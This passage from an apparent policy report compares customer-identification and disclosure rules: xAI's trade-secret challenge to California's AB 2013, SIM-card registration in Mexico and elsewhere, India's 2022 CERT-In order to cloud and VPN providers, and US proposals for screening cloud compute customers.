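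Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that the takings claim will succeed. xAI's most ambitious argument is that the law appropriates its property outright, and Hattingh knows of no case in which this has worked for a trade secret. Under a more conventional argument, the court would weigh the economic harm, the purpose of the law and what xAI could reasonably have expected when it invested. Hattingh points out that a developer can say it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries, and xAI itself posted a limited one the day after it sued.

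That is a strong answer to the claim that every summary reveals a trade secret, but a weaker one when the summary includes numbers. If the start-up's summary gave its training data as 30 trillion tokens, a rival who also had the compute figure from a BIS report could estimate the model's size without the Chinchilla rule. Dividing 3.1 × 10^25 by six times 30 trillion gives about 170 billion parameters used per token. The summary might count documents instead of tokens, and the law allows ranges for datasets that keep changing. But a lawyer who checks each disclosure separately could miss what a competitor can learn by combining them.

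### Public summaries and confidential reports

A win for xAI wouldn't necessarily make confidential reports to BIS unlawful, because a public summary ends the secrecy of everything in it and a report that BIS keeps confidential does not. Bernal also distinguished laws that make companies speak directly to the public from laws that make them report to the government. Reporting laws may face a less demanding free-speech test, but Fourth Amendment and Stored Communications Act objections to provider reports would remain.

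Confidential reporting also has a drawback, because customers, journalists and independent researchers can't check what the company told the government. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in the xAI appeal. Its page on the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws can break technology companies' "information monopolies". That argument makes sense for personal information in training data, where members of the public may recognize a risk that officials miss. It is harder to see what the public would gain from knowing the start-up's end date three months in advance. Hattingh, who is sympathetic to the California law, accepts that giving information only to regulators might meet some of the public's needs.

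Newer state laws protect secrets by allowing developers to redact what they publish. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 also exempts developers' safety-incident reports to the state from California's public-records law.

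New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also protects trade secrets. Hattingh expects both laws to be safer from takings claims than AB 2013, because of these exceptions and because their purpose, preventing disasters, is more urgent. But if the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI on free speech, redaction may not save other disclosure laws. Simpson (2026) warns in *xAI v. Bonta* that the case could weaken transparency laws nationwide.

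Redaction lets the developer decide first what counts as a trade secret. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original, which discourages abuse because a court or regulator might later compare the two versions. But redaction does little for a training-run report. A safety plan can still be informative with a few paragraphs missing, but BIS would learn almost nothing from a report without the compute total or the dates. BIS would need the real figures, and the start-up would depend on the agency to keep them secret.

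## Mandatory SIM-card registration

Few countries make cloud companies keep records of their customers' identities, so most claims about how such records would be used or misused are predictions. There is more experience with identifying mobile phone customers. According to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*, more than 160 governments make people identify themselves to get a SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to a network, and just over 35 also require biometrics, such as fingerprints or a face scan. An older statement from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, *Mandatory 'real name' registration by prepaid SIM card users*, put the number of countries at around 90.

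Mandatory registration laws mostly affect prepaid customers. Contract customers have usually passed a credit check and given a billing address, but a phone company has no business reason to know who bought a prepaid card. *SIM card registration*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, cites GSMA figures showing that 94% of subscriptions in Africa were prepaid, compared with 50% in Europe and 21% in North America. In much of Africa, registration therefore created a record of phone users where companies had kept almost none.

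### Who holds the register

The buyer of a SIM card shows an identity document, the seller records or checks the details, and the phone company activates the card. Countries differ in what happens to the record. In Mexico the phone companies keep it and, when asked, tell the authorities who owns a number. A 2021 Mexican law would instead have given the telecoms regulator a central register.

Germany combines the two approaches. Phone companies store the data, but a federal agency can search their databases automatically on behalf of the police and other authorities. The companies must set up their systems so that they don't notice these searches, which means they can't object to them. Leaving the records with private companies therefore protects customers only if officials have to ask the companies for them.

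### Mexico's first register

Mexico created a national register of mobile phone users, known as RENAUT, in February 2009 to fight kidnapping and extortion. The law required phone companies to collect each customer's name, address, nationality, identity-document details and fingerprint. In practice, people could register by text message, and existing customers had until April 2010.

Mexico's Congress abolished the country's first SIM-card register in April 2012. The Supreme Court (SCJN) later quoted the reasons given in the repeal bills in its ruling on the second register, *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y acumulada* (2025). False entries in the names of politicians, athletes and historical figures had appeared within hours of the launch. By mid-2010 the regulator estimated that between 10,000 and 50,000 entries were fake. Anyone could buy a fraudulently registered SIM card on the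 street for 70 pesos, or 50 pesos each in bulk. In June 2010 sellers were offering the whole register online for 500 pesos, delivered to the buyer's door on a disc.

The bills also compared crime before and after:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion calls per day | About 4,400 in 2008 | 6,400 in 2010 | Up 45% |
| Kidnappings per year | 2009 level | 2010 level | Up more than 8% |

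These figures don't show that registration increased crime. The legislators who cited them wanted to abolish the register, and the extortion figures came from civil-society groups. Mexico's drug war was getting worse in those years, and the comparison includes no similar country without a register. If registration had prevented a fifth of the calls, there would have been 8,000 a day without it, but the reported trend would have been the same.

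The numbers suggest that a register would not quickly make extortion rare. They are weaker evidence of what a well-run register could achieve, because Mexico had barely begun to verify the names people gave. The street price of a false identity, 70 pesos, is more informative because it shows that an extortionist could buy one for almost nothing.

### The biometric register

In April 2021 Mexico tried again with a register called PANAUT, which would have required biometric data from every mobile user, to be held by the telecommunications regulator, IFT. IFT itself challenged the law, citing its constitutional duty to promote access to telecommunications. A group of senators and the national data-protection authority brought the cases that the Supreme Court decided.

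The court struck down all of PANAUT in April 2022 by a majority of nine votes, according to *Voto Particular*, a separate opinion by Justice Ríos Farjat. It accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim but found that the government had equally suitable and less harmful ways to pursue it, such as intercepting a particular suspect's calls. Although most people would rather give their name than have the police listen to their calls, the court considered interception less harmful because it needs a judge's approval and targets a specific person or phone line, whereas PANAUT would have covered everybody.

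The court also drew on the failure of the first register. It said that criminals were unlikely to use phones registered to them, and that a security failure could help them commit the crimes the register was meant to prevent. Mexico City's human rights commission, CDHCM (2022), welcomed the decision and said that nobody had shown that registration reduces crime.

But the judges did not rule out all registration. Another part of the law already required phone companies to keep subscribers' names and addresses, and the judges treated this as a reason the government didn't need the biometric register.

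### The 2026 registration drive

Mexico's current rules, which took effect on January 9, 2026, require phone companies to link every mobile line to a named person or organization, usually through the CURP, a code that identifies each person in the population registry. El Financiero's *¿Dónde quedan tus datos al registrar tu línea telefónica?* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum defends the policy as a way to prevent extortion and said in August that the phone companies, not the government, hold the directory.

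The new scheme collects much less than its predecessors. *Identificación de líneas móviles y datos biométricos* (Sagaón and Chacón, 2026), a summary from the law firm ECIJA, lists what a company may keep: the customer's name, CURP or tax number, phone number, the type of identity document, the result and source of the check, and a reference number with the date and time. Customers who register online must pass a live face check, but the company may not store the image or a copy of the identity document.

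These limits didn't prevent a leak. On January 10, the day after registration began, specialists reported a flaw in the registration site of Telcel, the country's largest mobile company. Anyone who entered a phone number could see its owner's full name, CURP, tax number and email address, according to El Cronista's *Carlos Slim en peligro*. Telcel acknowledged a technical vulnerability. Vocero reported that the digital-rights group R3D asked the government to suspend registration and objected that the authorities could obtain the data without a court order.

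The site exposed no fingerprints or passport scans, so the rule against keeping them may have prevented a worse leak. But a name and a CURP are enough to make a fraudulent call more convincing. The site also exposed email addresses, which aren't on ECIJA's list of permitted registration data. Telcel may have held them for other reasons, in which case the registration site gave outsiders access to its ordinary customer records.

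Many people were slow to register. The government first planned to suspend unlinked lines on July 1, then set staggered deadlines running to December 31. A phone with a suspended line can still call emergency services but loses ordinary calls, text messages and mobile data. Benítez (2026), in *¿Adiós a todas tus redes sociales y apps de banco?*, also warned of effects on apps and mobile banking. Banks that send login codes by text message can't deliver them to a suspended line.

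Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) reports that people in Mexico had linked 107,828,727 lines to the mandatory registry by December 5. The regulator expected 119 million, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026), which left about 11 million unregistered. This figure does not measure how many people were without a phone, because some people own several lines and the deadlines for numbers ending in 8 and 9 had not yet passed. El Imparcial's *¿Cuánto cuesta recuperar mi línea telefónica si no la registré con CURP?* (2026) reports that the regulator also expects to remove about 25 million disused lines.

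It is too early to compare extortion before and after the registration drive, but the staggered deadlines could make a much better test than the 2010 figures. Suspensions began in August with numbers ending in 0, and numbers ending in 4 and 5 followed in October (Vanguardia, *Líneas telefónicas que deberán registrarse a la CURP*, 2026). The last digit of a phone number is practically random, so researchers could compare extortion calls from numbers with each final digit before and after that digit's deadline. If calls from numbers ending in 0 fell in August while calls from other numbers rose, criminals had probably just switched phones.

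### Names, addresses and Breyer v. Germany

Patrick and Jonas Breyer, German privacy campaigners, bought prepaid SIM cards and had to give their names, addresses and dates of birth. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that making phone companies store these details violated their right to respect for private life. On January 30, 2020, the court ruled against them by six votes to one, as it announced in *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards* (2020).

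The court called the interference limited because the law covered only basic identity details, not whom the Breyers called or where they went. The court also relied on safeguards on officials' access to the data. Only authorities concerned with crime, public safety or national security could request it, they had to need it for their work, and independent data-protection authorities supervised the system.

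The Breyers could point out that criminals can use false names or other people's phones. The court accepted this but thought a rule could be useful even if people could evade it. It also gave Germany some freedom to choose its policy because European countries disagreed. According to *ECtHR* (2020), an article by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, 15 members of the Council of Europe required registration of prepaid SIM cards at the time and 32 did not.

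The dissenting judge, Carlo Ranzoni, thought the interference was more serious than the majority did and the safeguards too weak. German officials could search the data without approval from a judge or another independent body, and the people concerned would usually never learn of it. Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, agreed with the majority's conclusion but criticized its selective use of judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

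Ranzoni's objection to the safeguards is persuasive. A person who doesn't know about a search can't complain to the data-protection authority, so the authority has to find most abuses itself. But the ruling on Germany is consistent with the Mexican one, because Germany stored names, addresses and birth dates, while Mexico planned to collect everyone's biometrics.

### Whether registration reduces crime

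Governments say that registering every phone to a named owner helps the police catch criminals. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) states that there was no empirical evidence so far that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA's members have a reason to be skeptical because they pay for the checks. But they can also benefit, because verified customers can use services such as mobile money, which lets people send and store money by phone. GSMA presents this wider access as an advantage of registration, provided that operators can check documents reliably.

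The statement dates from 2016, so it can't show what later registers achieved. It also concerns crime rates, and a register could help detectives solve individual cases without noticeably changing the number of crimes. The European court relied on this narrower benefit in *Breyer*, and BIS sought the same benefit when it wanted files that would help trace hackers. To test it, researchers would need to know how often a name in the register led investigators to the right person, and how often it led them to someone whose identity a criminal had used.

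Poor verification makes the second outcome more likely. The Philippines introduced registration in 2022 and required a selfie. The following year, investigators told senators that they had registered a SIM card with a picture of a smiling monkey.

### Leaks, lost lines and new uses

Mexico's leaks were not unusual. In 2022 a hacker calling himself Bjorka offered to sell what he said were 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including phone numbers and national identity numbers. The communications ministry denied that the data had come from its systems. In 2026 Indonesia made biometric checks compulsory for new registrations (Biometric Update, *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*, 2026). The checks should make it harder to register a card with a stolen identity number. However, if a company or ministry stored the facial images and they leaked, customers could not change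 the exposed biometric data.

In April 2022, after a deadline for linking phone lines to national identity numbers had passed, the Nigerian government ordered phone companies to block outgoing calls from the more than 70 million lines that were still not linked. Fewer than half of Nigerians had an identity number at the time, so many customers could not have complied just by filling in a form. Some of the blocked lines were spares, as in Mexico, but people without papers had no legal way to keep using their phones normally.

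A registered phone number can also serve as proof of identity for other purposes. China has required online platforms to know their users' real identities since 2017, and platforms commonly comply by asking for a phone number, which the phone company has already linked to a name. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* warns that registration lets a government infer who is probably making a call or sending a message. When websites also collect the number, the register can help identify who wrote a post.

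### SIM cards and rented compute

The comparison below is an inference from these cases, not a finding by a court or study. It distinguishes a duty to identify every cloud customer from a duty that applies only to very large compute orders.

| | SIM cards | Every cloud account | Very large orders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Nearly every adult | Anyone who rents a server, from students to multinationals | Perhaps a few dozen companies |
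| What the file can reveal | Who owns a number and, with call records, who talks to whom | Who runs a website and roughly where they log in | A developer's training plans |
| Cost of exclusion | No ordinary calls or mobile data, and perhaps no banking | A website or small business may have to move or close | A project worth millions of dollars may stop |
| Ways around the check | A street seller, a foreign SIM card, a borrowed phone | A stolen account, a foreign provider, a server at home | A front company, a foreign provider, a private data center |

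Experience with SIM-card registration is most relevant to a rule that would cover every cloud account. Stolen cloud logins are traded much as fraudulently registered SIM cards are, and a large database of customer details can leak even if it holds little about each customer. Identity checks might be less reliable for cloud accounts than for phones. A Mexican phone company can check a CURP against one national registry, but an American cloud company would have to judge documents from nearly 200 countries, usually without access to the registries behind them.

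SIM registers could also make a cloud register more dangerous. Under BIS's draft, the opposition editor would have to give her phone number to the company that rents her a server. If her country registers SIM cards, the police there could use that number to find her even if the company had accepted a false name and address. She might avoid this with a foreign SIM card, but a less careful dissident would probably use her own phone.

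Exclusion is a weaker argument against cloud checks than against SIM registration. A Nigerian trader without identity papers needs a phone every day but probably doesn't rent a server. The people most at risk of exclusion from cloud services are those who have papers but don't want to show them, such as the editor, and those whose documents a foreign company can't verify. They could sometimes use another host, though a duty on all American providers would remove many obvious alternatives.

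A rule for very large orders avoids most of these problems. The Lisbon start-up has incorporation papers, a bank account and lawyers, and it can't rent 2,000 chips for 60 days from a street vendor, as someone might buy a SIM card. Splitting the order among 20 false accounts would be awkward, because training a large model normally requires the chips to exchange data over a fast network. A front company would be a better disguise, and checking passport scans would do little to expose it. The provider would have to investigate who owns the company and who pays its bills.

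*Breyer* would support part of such a rule in Europe. The provider could argue that the founder's name and address reveal no more than the Breyers' details did. The judgment gives less support for keeping two years of login records, since the court emphasized that Germany's SIM register contained no such data. It gives even less support for reporting training runs, because German officials had to request a person's details for a particular task, whereas BIS wanted providers to send the start-up's details without being asked.

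Phone registers are also poor evidence on two objections specific to large AI customers. They can't show whether a government would later extend a narrow rule to small customers, because SIM registration generally covered ordinary users from the start. They are weak evidence on trade secrets because a competitor gains little by learning who owns a phone number, but could profit from knowing when the start-up's training run will end.

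## India's 2022 order to cloud and VPN providers

India already makes cloud companies identify their customers. On April 28, 2022, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, ordered data centers, cloud providers, VPN services and companies that rent out virtual private servers (shares of a machine that work like separate computers) to keep records on every customer. CERT-In explained in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) that companies sometimes lacked the information officials needed to investigate cyberattacks.

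The order covers both Indian and foreign customers, so providers don't have to determine which customers are foreign, whereas BIS's draft would require them to. It also has no size threshold, so providers must keep the same records on a student renting one small server as on a company renting 2,000 chips. The order mentions AI only as something hackers might attack, in a list of incidents that companies must report within six hours.

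### The customer file

Suppose the Lisbon start-up rents its 2,000 chips from a provider in Mumbai. The provider must record seven pieces of information and make sure they are accurate, but the order explicitly requires it to validate only the name and contact details.

| What the provider must record | Explicit duty to validate | What the start-up's file might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | The company's registered name |
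| Dates of hire | No | March 1 to April 29 |
| Network addresses allotted to or used by the customer | No | The addresses of its rented machines |
| Email address, network address and time at sign-up | No | The founder's work email and the office's internet connection |
| Purpose of hiring the service | No | "Training a language model" |
| Address and phone numbers | Yes | The Lisbon office |
| "Ownership pattern" | No | A private company, with its directors' names |

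For a customer's ownership pattern, CERT-In (2022) asks in its official FAQ only for the type of customer and "brief particulars of key management", not for the beneficial owners. A front company could therefore comply by naming its nominal director. The order requires the customer's purpose, which BIS left off its list of identity details, but not payment details, which BIS wanted. The purpose may be the most sensitive detail in an AI developer's file, though the order doesn't seem to prevent the developer from giving a vague answer such as "data processing".

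The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted that CERT-In didn't explain how to validate a customer. The order lists acceptable identity documents, such as passports and voter cards, but only for cryptocurrency companies, which have separate rules. A cautious cloud provider might therefore ask for a passport scan, while a less strict one might send a code to the customer's phone.

Providers must keep the file for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in BIS's draft. A separate duty requires them to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. According to the Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, the logging duty also covers a wide range of organisations other than cloud companies, including search engines, social media platforms, online shops and government bodies.

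CERT-In has been inconsistent about where companies must keep the logs. The order requires them to be kept in India. One answer in the FAQ lets companies store them abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time, but the next says that anyone serving Indian users must maintain them "in Indian jurisdiction". The FAQ also states that it isn't a legal document, so a careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on the more lenient answer.

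In 2022 the maximum penalty for disobeying the order was a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both. CERT-In promised to use these penalties reasonably and only for deliberate violations. The fine would be negligible for a large cloud company, but the threat of prison gives its managers in India a good reason to comply.

### Orders without a judge

CERT-In can order a company to provide information without first asking a judge. According to the FAQ, a request for logs must come from an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank. CERT-In also says in the FAQ that it will ask for information case by case after cyber incidents and has no "standing arrangement" to receive it. On that account, the order requires providers to collect and keep customer records and disclose them on demand, but does not require routine reports on customers like the training-run reports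 in BIS's draft.

The order itself lets CERT-In demand information for "protective and preventive actions" and set the format and deadline, "up to and including near real-time". A promise in an FAQ doesn't remove that power, just as the Justice Department's letter didn't narrow the expanded FISA definition.

### The objections and the government's answers

In *CERT-In Guidelines on Cybersecurity*, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called on CERT-In to withdraw the order. The foundation objected to the risk of state surveillance, to companies keeping data longer than they need it, and to the lack of public consultation. CERT-In replied that it had consulted stakeholders in March 2022. Both accounts may be true, since officials can meet companies without showing the public a draft. SFLC.in, a legal group that works on digital freedoms, argued that CERT-In had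 exceeded its powers under the Information Technology Act.

Microsoft, Adobe and other large companies warned in a letter that "global threat actors" might target the logs, according to Entrackr, an Indian technology news site. The VPN companies Nord, Proton, Express and Surfshark said they were technically unable to comply, as ISAS (2022), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, reported. Most VPNs don't collect the personal details CERT-In wanted. That claim is probably too strong, because a company that sells subscriptions could ask subscribers for their names, although it would then have trouble selling anonymity.

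CERT-In exempted corporate VPNs, such as those employees use to reach their office network, and applied the customer-record duty only to VPN companies that offer "Internet proxy like services" to the general public. Its *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the whole order for small firms from late June to September 25 and gave larger providers until the same date to validate customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. CERT-In still required providers to keep the same customer details for five years.

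The government defended the order more aggressively in court. In a December 2022 filing quoted in MediaNama's *Indian government staunchly defends its rules for VPN providers in Delhi HC* (2022), it argued that "only the unscrupulous elements may be wary" of giving basic identity information. But the opposition editor could be wary without being unscrupulous. The government also cited Russia, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates as other countries that regulate VPNs, though these examples probably did not reassure her.

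In a filing obtained by Entrackr, the government said the order isn't surveillance because providers keep logs for only 180 days and hand them over only when officials are investigating a specific cybercrime. But the 180 days apply to system logs. Providers keep the customer file, which includes the network addresses the customer used, for five years after the account closes, so an investigator with an address from an old attack might still be able to match it to a name.

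Critics had suggested that VPN companies start logging a user only after the authorities told them that the person was committing crimes. The government rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of responding quickly. The objection is reasonable because an attacker may be gone before anyone sends the notice. It justifies keeping some records for a while, but not for five years after the customer has left.

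### The VPN companies leave

ExpressVPN was the first major VPN company to remove its physical servers from India, in June 2022. By December, Entrackr counted eight companies that had announced the same step: ExpressVPN, NordVPN, Surfshark, Proton VPN, IPVanish, Private Internet Access, CyberGhost and VPN Unlimited.

The VPN companies kept serving customers in India, who could connect through servers in other countries. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian IP addresses, using servers in Singapore and Britain. The government told Entrackr that the order applies to any VPN company with users in India, wherever its servers are, but it had little power over companies with no equipment or staff in the country.

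Some of the cost fell on Indian businesses. Web Werks, a data-center company, told Entrackr that centers hosting the VPN companies' servers would lose business if those companies left. TechRadar, a consumer technology site, pointed out that the departing companies were international firms that could afford to leave. Smaller Indian providers, such as a hosting company in Pune, were in a worse position because they had to comply, close or sue.

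The withdrawals are good evidence for a prediction American cloud companies made to BIS, that customers can end up with foreign providers that don't check them. *Will VPNs Be Banned In India* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that VPN use in India has grown despite the rules. This growth doesn't show that Indians are comfortable with identity checks, because many of the best-known services never introduced them.

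Companies that rent out thousands of AI chips can't leave a country as easily as VPN companies can. A VPN company can replace a few rented servers in Mumbai with a few in Singapore, and most customers will hardly notice, but a large data center takes years to build. An American rule would also apply to American companies in their own country, so Amazon or Microsoft couldn't escape it by moving machines. Their customers could still leave, but the Lisbon start-up would have to find 2,000 connected chips elsewhere, while a VPN user in Delhi only had to choose a different server in the app.

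Much less is known about what cloud companies did. None of the largest is known to have left India over the order, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since announced large investments in Indian data centers, so a general duty to identify customers evidently didn't make India unworkable for them. They already held most of the required information for billing and, unlike VPN companies, had not built their business on knowing little about their customers. It's unclear how thoroughly they validate customers or what it costs. That information could have helped settle the dispute over BIS's cost estimate.

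### The case in the Delhi High Court

The Pune company, SnTHostings, sells web hosting, virtual private servers and a VPN. In September 2022, with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, it challenged the requirements to keep customer files and 180-day logs. It argued that they violate the rights to privacy and to do business, and that CERT-In has no power to make a company collect information it otherwise wouldn't.

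This last argument goes further than CDT's position, which accepts record-keeping duties. It is also the most relevant to cloud customers in general, because it would rule out keeping the files without a court having to decide how private a name and address are.

SnTHostings based its privacy argument on a judgment in which India's Supreme Court struck down a rule linking every bank account to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The court said a measure against money laundering could not treat every resident as a suspicious person. That helps SnTHostings, since CERT-In's order also covers every customer, whether or not they are suspected of anything. But Indian banks still have to identify their customers, so the judgment doesn't rule out all identity checks.

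The government called the case "proxy litigation" on behalf of NordVPN, ExpressVPN and Surfshark, which as foreign companies could not claim the constitutional right to do business. It also alleged that SnTHostings already collected the data the order requires. If so, complying may add little to the company's burden, but CERT-In could still have lacked the power to issue the order.

Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules* reports that Justice Yashwant Varma gave CERT-In four weeks to reply. The government's filing is dated December 8, and the next hearing was due in February 2023. The court appears not to have ruled since, and the order remains in force.

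### Four years of thin enforcement

In July 2026 an anonymous senior official told The Indian Express that VPN companies "have simply refused to comply" with the 2022 order, according to TechRadar's *India weighs stricter VPN regulations to stop users from bypassing internet blocks*. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, made a similar complaint on the record, saying that many VPN companies serve India from elsewhere without registering there (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

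No prosecution for failing to keep customer records seems to have become public. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after an order from the home ministry, but it's unclear whether missing customer records were the reason.

There is also no published count of how often officials have asked for the files, how often a file identified an attacker, or how often it contained a false name. Outsiders are unlikely to get these numbers from CERT-In, because the government exempted the agency from most of India's freedom of information law in November 2023. Supporters of customer screening therefore can't cite India as proof that screening catches hackers.

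Critics can't cite the order as proof of abuse, because no leak or political misuse of the customer records has come to light. That is only weak reassurance, since each provider holds its own records, a customer might never learn that officials had requested hers, and the VPN companies that worried the government most don't have the records. The order also provides little evidence about trade-secret objections, because it doesn't require providers to record chip counts or the amount of compute used in a training run.

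India offers somewhat better evidence of how demands on providers can grow. CERT-In justified the 2022 order as a way to investigate cyberattacks. In April 2026 the IT ministry told VPN companies to block banned gambling and prediction-market sites. Its advisory, summarized by Mondaq (2026), also told them to help authorized agencies verify identities and investigate offenses under any law, or risk losing their protection from liability for what users do. The duty to help investigators was already in India's 2021 rules for online platforms in nearly the same form, but the ministry was now using it in a campaign against betting.

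The government is also working on a full VPN law that could require local offices and compliance officers and punish violations with prison. Officials want it mainly because people use VPNs to reach content the government has blocked. These later measures rest on other legal powers, and the government might well have pursued them without the 2022 order. But officials also cited the fact that VPN companies avoided that order by moving their servers abroad. The government had no local employees to hold responsible then, and the new law's office requirement would change that.

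## Rules that collect less: thresholds, self-reporting and short retention

India's order treats small and large customers alike. Commenters on BIS's 2024 draft proposed several ways to collect less. Some would change whose details a provider collects or how long it keeps them, while others would change who reports to the government. The proposals therefore address different objections.

### Screening only large orders

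Under Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, providers would screen only customers whose compute use passed a threshold. Officials and industry would set it high enough to cover developers of the most advanced models and few others, so a student using one small server would not be screened. Providers would keep records on the customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. Officials would revise the threshold as the technology changed.

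BSA wanted to replace the draft's vague test of what a model might be able to do with a fixed threshold for the AI reports. It suggested the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. It admitted that this threshold could cover too much, because a provider can't tell what a large computing order is for, and too little, because some smaller models are powerful. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of BSA's threshold.

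A high threshold removes the privacy and civil-liberties objections for nearly everyone, since the opposition editor's server would never come close to it. But it is useless for tracing hackers, who can run a phishing campaign from one cheap machine. This is a good reason to write separate rules for hacking and AI, as BSA also asked.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a regulator who wants to track a particular dangerous capability would have to keep lowering the compute threshold. It would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies. A regulator who cares only about the most advanced models could raise the threshold instead. Officials should say in advance which they plan to do.

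### Reports from the customer

BSA's proposal would shift routine reporting from cloud providers to foreign customers, who would report their own compute use. This avoids the Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers rather than customers, and lets customers report without disclosing their training practices to a provider that builds rival models. The government would still receive a list of lawful AI projects, so the proposal weakens the civil-liberties objection but doesn't remove it.

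The regulator would lose an independent check. If the Lisbon start-up reported 1.1 × 10^26 operations and used three times as many, its bill would suggest a problem, but the provider would have checked only that a notice existed. BIS could subpoena the bill if it already had doubts. A dishonest customer could file a notice in the name of a front company, and the provider would have no duty to ask who was behind it. Fining a foreign company with no American assets is difficult, so the main punishment would be losing access to the chips.

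### Deleting sooner

CDT wanted the final rule to list which documents prove that someone is a US person, and to require providers to destroy them promptly after checking. It also asked BIS to reconsider the two-year retention period for foreigners and to require less data for a shorter time, but didn't name a figure. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. It cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is. The guidance advises organizations to collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

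Both proposals mainly reduce the harm from theft. A thief who broke in 20 months after the start-up closed its account would find no passport scan or screening file, though the billing department might still have the start-up's invoices.

The regulator loses little if companies destroy the documents. Without them, an inspector couldn't tell whether an employee had accepted an obvious forgery, but a record of the document type, the date and the result would show that somebody had done the check. Mexico's 2026 phone rules let companies keep roughly this information.

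The 90-day limit would hinder investigations more. From March 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a widely used network-management program made by SolarWinds, and nobody exposed the campaign until December. If the spies had closed a rented account in April, a provider following BSA's proposal would have deleted the file by the end of July. Investigators can order a provider to preserve records, but only once they know which account to ask about.

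As a compromise, the provider could keep a record of the network addresses it had assigned to each customer's machines, so that investigators could trace an attack to an account, but after 90 days delete the addresses the customer logged in from. This would protect the privacy of the editor's movements, but it would hinder investigations in which the name on the account was false and the login addresses were the only remaining clue.

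### Exempting providers that fight abuse

Section 7.306 of the draft would let the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider from the identity program if it had an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a set of security practices that deter misuse. The exemption would not extend to training-run reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) recommended making such programs the default and identity checks the fallback. The Institute argued that checks would merely inconvenience sophisticated state hackers. They could recruit an American to open an account, or sign up under an invented American identity through an American network address, and would then face less scrutiny than an honest foreign customer.

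The draft also let providers run a deterrence program as a consortium, and the Institute for Security and Technology thought providers in allied countries might join voluntarily. But it doubted that companies would invest in a program without knowing what BIS would accept. It wanted BIS to publish minimum standards and to suspend the one-year deadline for identity checks while a provider built its program. A provider whose program BIS found inadequate would get a chance to fix it. BSA went further and proposed that a recognized cybersecurity certification should qualify a provider without a formal application.

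An exempt provider would collect less about who its customers are but might watch more closely what they do. That helps the editor, who could stay anonymous as long as her server behaved normally. But detecting attacks can mean monitoring traffic, which creates a different privacy risk. Consortium members might also share details of customers they had expelled, which the Stored Communications Act doesn't forbid. If one provider wrongly expelled a customer, the others might refuse her too, so BIS's minimum standards would need to cover such mistakes as well as attacks.

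Collecting less would also leave investigators with less information. If an attack got past the program, the account might contain only a false name and a prepaid card number.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) screens customers by ownership as well as size. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to get a license.

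"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

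The table compares this threshold with BSA's, rounding an H100's speed up to 10^15 operations a second.

| Order of H100 chips | Most operations it could perform | Reaches 10^26 operations? | TPP | Exceeds 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for a year | 3.2 × 10^24 | No | 1.6 million | No |
| 760 for 60 days | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | 12.0 million | Just |
| 2,000 for 60 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | 32 million | Yes |
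| 10,000 for 120 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Only at full speed | 158 million | Yes |

BIS's threshold is much lower in practice. At 40% of capacity, 760 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. BIS's threshold is also better for privacy, because a provider can apply it by counting the chips in an order. To apply BSA's threshold accurately, the provider would have to track how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used.

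#### What providers must learn

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS had treated cloud computing as outside export controls since 2009. Providers therefore had little export-control reason to investigate who owned a remote customer. BIS now requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether persons in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

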